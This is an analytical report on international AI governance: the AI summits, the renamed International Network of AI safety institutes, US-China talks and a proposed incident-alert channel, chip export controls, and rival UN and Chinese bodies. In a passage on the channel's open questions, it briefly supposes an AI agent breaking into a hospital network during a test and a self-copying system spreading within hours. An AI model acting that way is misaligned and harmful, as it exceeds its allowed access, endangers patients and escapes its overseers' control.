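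France had broadened the agenda of the Paris summit to include jobs, energy use and AI for the public good. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The US and Britain, which had founded the first safety institutes, both refused to sign the summit's declaration, but gave different reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little on national security. China, India and several African countries signed it.

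India was the first developing country to host a summit in the AI series. Its declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through skills, wider access and economic growth. The US, Britain and China signed it, along with far more developing countries than had signed at Bletchley. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The US could still sign because the declaration required so little. Companies made a more specific promise in New Delhi to strengthen the testing of their models in more languages and cultural settings. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027.

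The theme changed for several reasons. Hosts tend to promote their own priorities, and both France and India wanted investment. Donald Trump's return as president in January 2025 brought in an American administration suspicious of the word "safety". Poorer countries also had good reasons to ask for a different theme. A government whose hospitals can't afford computing power may see being left out of AI as a more immediate problem than losing control of it, and has little reason to attend a summit that ignores this.

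Some official safety work moved outside the summits, so they are not a measure of all of it. The *International AI Safety Report* and the joint tests continued after the summits moved away from safety. But the summits were the only regular occasion when senior American and Chinese officials discussed frontier risks with the companies that create them, and no other body has taken over that role. The rise from 28 countries to 88 countries and organisations is also poor evidence of growing cooperation on safety, because the later text was less demanding of frontier developers.

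### The International Network's members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes came out of the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. UK AISI lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement that led to the Network but take part only through the European Union. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country is a member. India is not a member either, although it announced its own safety institute in January 2025.

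China's absence matters most because nearly all the leading models come from China or the US. One possible explanation for it is that China at first had no single body that corresponded to the members' institutes. That explanation became weaker in February 2025, when several Chinese research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Public documents do not make clear whether China ever asked to join or whether the members considered inviting it.

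An invitation now looks unlikely. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the purposes of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence". The last of these makes the Network partly an instrument of the rivalry that a wider membership would need to bridge. The statement's promise to advocate for American interests is better known but less remarkable, because every government presumably does that in an international body, and the US was just unusually open about it.

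The members' budgets also differ. Britain's institute began as a taskforce with £100 million. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia gave its institute A$29.9 million over four. A small institute can contribute native speakers and local knowledge to a joint test, but it usually depends on a larger one for software and for contacts with the companies.

### Why the Network changed its name

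Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, which many observers took to mean that the institute would leave bias and free speech to others. The US followed in June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. His department said the renamed American institute would represent the country's interests abroad and guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. The Network did the same that December, replacing "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

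Some evidence suggests that this was a retreat from safety. The new name describes the Network's method but not its purpose. The Network ran all three of its joint tests before the change, and the guidance it has published since doesn't cover tests of safeguards. UK AISI describes the Network as having "re-focused" its work on the science of evaluation, which sounds narrower than the research, testing and advice members discussed in San Francisco.

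The other reading is that the members gave up a word to keep the US in the Network. The Trump administration had cancelled plans for staff from the American institute to attend the Paris summit, so the US could well have withdrawn completely. Instead, the American institute hosted the San Diego meeting that December, and its draft guidance became a main source for the Network's own. Almost any safety policy also depends on measuring what models can do. For example, a government that wants to restrict models that can help build biological weapons first needs a reliable test to identify them.

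The second reading seems a better explanation of the name, though no member has confirmed it. It doesn't rule out a retreat, because the US may have stayed on condition that the work became narrower. The subjects of the Network's next tests will be better evidence than its name. The members will have lost little if those tests cover dangerous abilities and loss of control, but if they cover only general performance, the Network will have lost much of its purpose despite keeping its members.

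Britain became the Network's coordinator for 2026 and promised more detailed guidance by the end of the year. The Network began publishing it in July, which is a better record than most summit promises have. But the coordinator can't require anything of the other members, and the Network can't demand a model from a company, so it can do only what the developers and its most reluctant important member allow.

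### US-China talks before 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI at a one-day meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and they did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

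In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. The promise was easy to make because neither government had much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. It included no inspections, and it is hard to see how either side could check the software in the other's nuclear command system. Still, a clear public rule on the most dangerous use of AI has some value, because officials on either side who oppose automation can now cite it.

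Contact resumed at a higher level when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credits the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* is more cautious, summarizing specialists' views of the new channels as an "uncertain promise". Relations were tense at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the visit, Kratsios wrote a White House memo alleging "industrial-scale" Chinese theft of the most advanced American AI.

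The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then became the main American voice on the subject. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Three months later, in Manhattan, he gave Chinese officials a proposal for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the system as covering incidents that could threaten national security.

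A finance minister led the talks on AI safety because the two sides were already meeting about trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), from Chinese state media, quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. It was the first only under that mechanism, since the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva. Using the trade talks gave AI a regular place on the agenda and the attention of powerful officials. But a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt work on AI incidents, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

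### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. The American wording below is the White House's, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording is from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

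| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
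| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text doesn't use it, so it is doubtful that they agreed to this in the way the White House described.

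Neither side seems to mind the difference much. In the Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, in November, Xi talks about AI and Trump talks about "super intelligence". The two names probably refer to the same thing, and accepting both is a sensible way to avoid an argument about vocabulary. But the channel will eventually need a definition. If American officials came to interpret "SI" as researchers do, they could decide that the channel didn't cover a serious accident involving an ordinary model.

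The legal status of the agreement is also vague. On 25 September, before the White House published its list, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two lists don't really change that, because they are parallel summaries, not a jointly signed text. A week later, the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still presented the system as a future US proposal. Perhaps the leaders had accepted the idea and left their officials to design it.

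### What the incident channel leaves open

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese list doesn't mention either subject.

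A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

| Open question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | Too low a threshold would bury serious cases among minor faults, while too high a threshold would lose early warnings |
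| Who answers? | A diplomat can pass on a message but may not understand a technical report |
| How quickly must a government report? | A system that copies itself could spread within hours |
| Must companies tell their government? | A government can't pass on what it doesn't know |
| What should the other side do next? | It might disconnect networks, ask for help or retaliate |
| Does the channel cover military systems? | The two armed forces are working on a separate agreement about crises |
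| May the recipient use the information as it likes? | Fear of sanctions, lawsuits or hacking would discourage reports |

To see how these gaps could matter, suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network during an internal test. The company notices three days later and tells the US government, which has to decide whether this is a "serious incident". Meanwhile, Chinese investigators trace the attack to an American address. They may reasonably suspect American intelligence if no warning has arrived, and they may think a late warning is a cover story.

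In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of mistake. He cites Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a useful precedent, but argues that the US and China have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond. Someone could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. Governments also can't warn each other about an accident that nobody has noticed, as in the Australian case.

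A hotline also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat such contact as a sign of good relations that it can withhold when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want it. An incident channel will work only if the people running it have standing permission to answer, whatever the state of relations.

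Officials could check with little effort whether the channel works by exchanging a test message each month and running an exercise based on an invented accident. They could also publish the threshold for an alert without revealing any secrets. As far as the public record shows, they have not yet done any of this.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), they talked for about an hour, and trade, Taiwan, Iran and farming were also on the agenda. AI can't have received more than a small part of that hour.

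The two governments' accounts again differed. In the official Chinese account, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi called for the countries to prevent AI's security risks and ensure that AI is "always under human control". The account doesn't mention the incident channel, the AI dialogue or military AI. It is therefore uncertain whether the November exchange both sides had promised took place as a separate meeting, as part of the leaders' talks, or at all.

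The next day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included it.

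Bessent's description was also inconsistent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major military actions". The difference matters for a ship's defences, which may shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. That would break a rule about all military decisions but probably not one about major actions. Until both governments publish the same wording, the agreement is better understood as one participant's recollection.

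Trump's public statements on AI guardrails have been mixed. In September he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve America's lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) both report that in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Yet Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump also said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details.

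These positions are compatible if Trump will accept arrangements between two great powers but not rules made by all countries. An incident channel would fit that preference because it needs only two members. Such arrangements would be less helpful to other countries where accidents might happen, which would have no say in them. Australia, for example, would learn nothing from a US-China channel about an American AI agent in its health records.

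### Chips and remote access

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is still the best that Chinese buyers can get, and that they need a licence to buy even that. But a Chinese company could use better chips without importing them, by renting time on them over the internet from a data centre in another country.

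On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls as part of the annual defence bill.

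Supporters can argue that the controls make cooperation safer. If a rival can't easily catch up, the leader risks less by sharing safety methods and can be more careful, as the simplest race models also predict. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that competition had nothing to do with the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions.

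The two subjects look more closely connected from Beijing. Chinese diplomats complained about American restrictions at the UN in 2023 and again in Geneva in 2024. A government that believes its partner is trying to hold it back may suspect that safety talks have the same purpose. Analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. But the evidence so far supports Bessent's view, since China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting and still called for cooperation on AI.

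The controls may also cause problems in the longer term. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If China succeeds, the US will lose some of its influence over how Chinese companies use computing power. Verification would also become harder, because checks built into chips would have to work on hardware from two rival industries.

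### China's new organisation and the UN dialogue

China has also tried to build institutions of its own. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later 29 countries signed the agreement to found it. The US and its main allies are not members. Many countries probably joined more for practical help with training, infrastructure and access to models than because of any shared view of frontier risk.

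The organisation is too new to judge by results. It could help spread testing skills to countries that the International Network has ignored. It could also become a rival group with its own standards, in which case a developer might have to pass two sets of tests and each group would distrust the other's results. An early sign of which of these is happening would be whether the organisation uses or recognises any of the Network's methods, most of which are public.

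The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every country and covers only civilian AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with the scientific panel. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Its chairs publish a non-binding summary of the discussion. This format makes it easy for countries to attend and gives poorer ones a voice, but it isn't designed for the detailed work that a joint test or an incident channel requires.

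American opposition further limits the UN dialogue. Kratsios told the UN in September 2025 that the US rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The dialogue produces a chairs' summary, which is far from centralised control, so he was probably objecting to where the process might lead. The US was more cooperative in 2024, when China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the General Assembly and the US then supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

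The three official efforts and these two newer bodies now overlap but still leave gaps. The US belongs to the Network without China, while China leads the new organisation, which the US has not joined. Both are members of the UN, but the US is wary of doing much there. The two countries willingly come together only at the summits and in the direct talks, neither of which has its own technical staff.

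### Is there any point in talking to a rival?

Some people in both the US and China think calls for joint caution are a trick. In September 2026, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, the heads of several American AI companies called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help the US.

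A limit on both countries can't leave each of them behind the other, so the two governments' suspicions can't both be right about the same proposal. But each suspicion makes sense if the proposal is for one side to slow down and hope the other follows. This is an argument for making restraint conditional and checkable, which the two governments would have to arrange through talks.

A more practical doubt is that China can suspend talks whenever it wants something. In July 2024 it halted discussions on nuclear arms control because the US had sold weapons to Taiwan. Talks can also create false confidence, as the ban on biological weapons did while the Soviet Union was secretly making them. Given the accusations in Kratsios's memo, American officials have a reason to fear that exchanging methods for testing models would give China more than the US got back.

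People who favour talks usually accept that the United States and China are rivals, and see the rivalry as a reason to talk. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before their first AI crisis, since officials who have never spoken will find it hard to start during one. Amodei argued that regulating frontier AI would require cooperation between the two countries, although he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

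Considering the purpose of the talks resolves much of this disagreement. Rivalry is a serious obstacle to sharing tests of dangerous abilities, because one side could misuse what it learned. It is a much smaller obstacle to an incident channel, which doesn't require either side to trust the other's intentions and reveals little that would help a rival build better AI. Rivals also need such a channel more, since friendly countries are unlikely to mistake an accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he too warns that distrust could hinder them.

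Bessent acknowledged that "our interests will not always coincide." *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and announcing there who will answer the incident line would be a modest but useful step.
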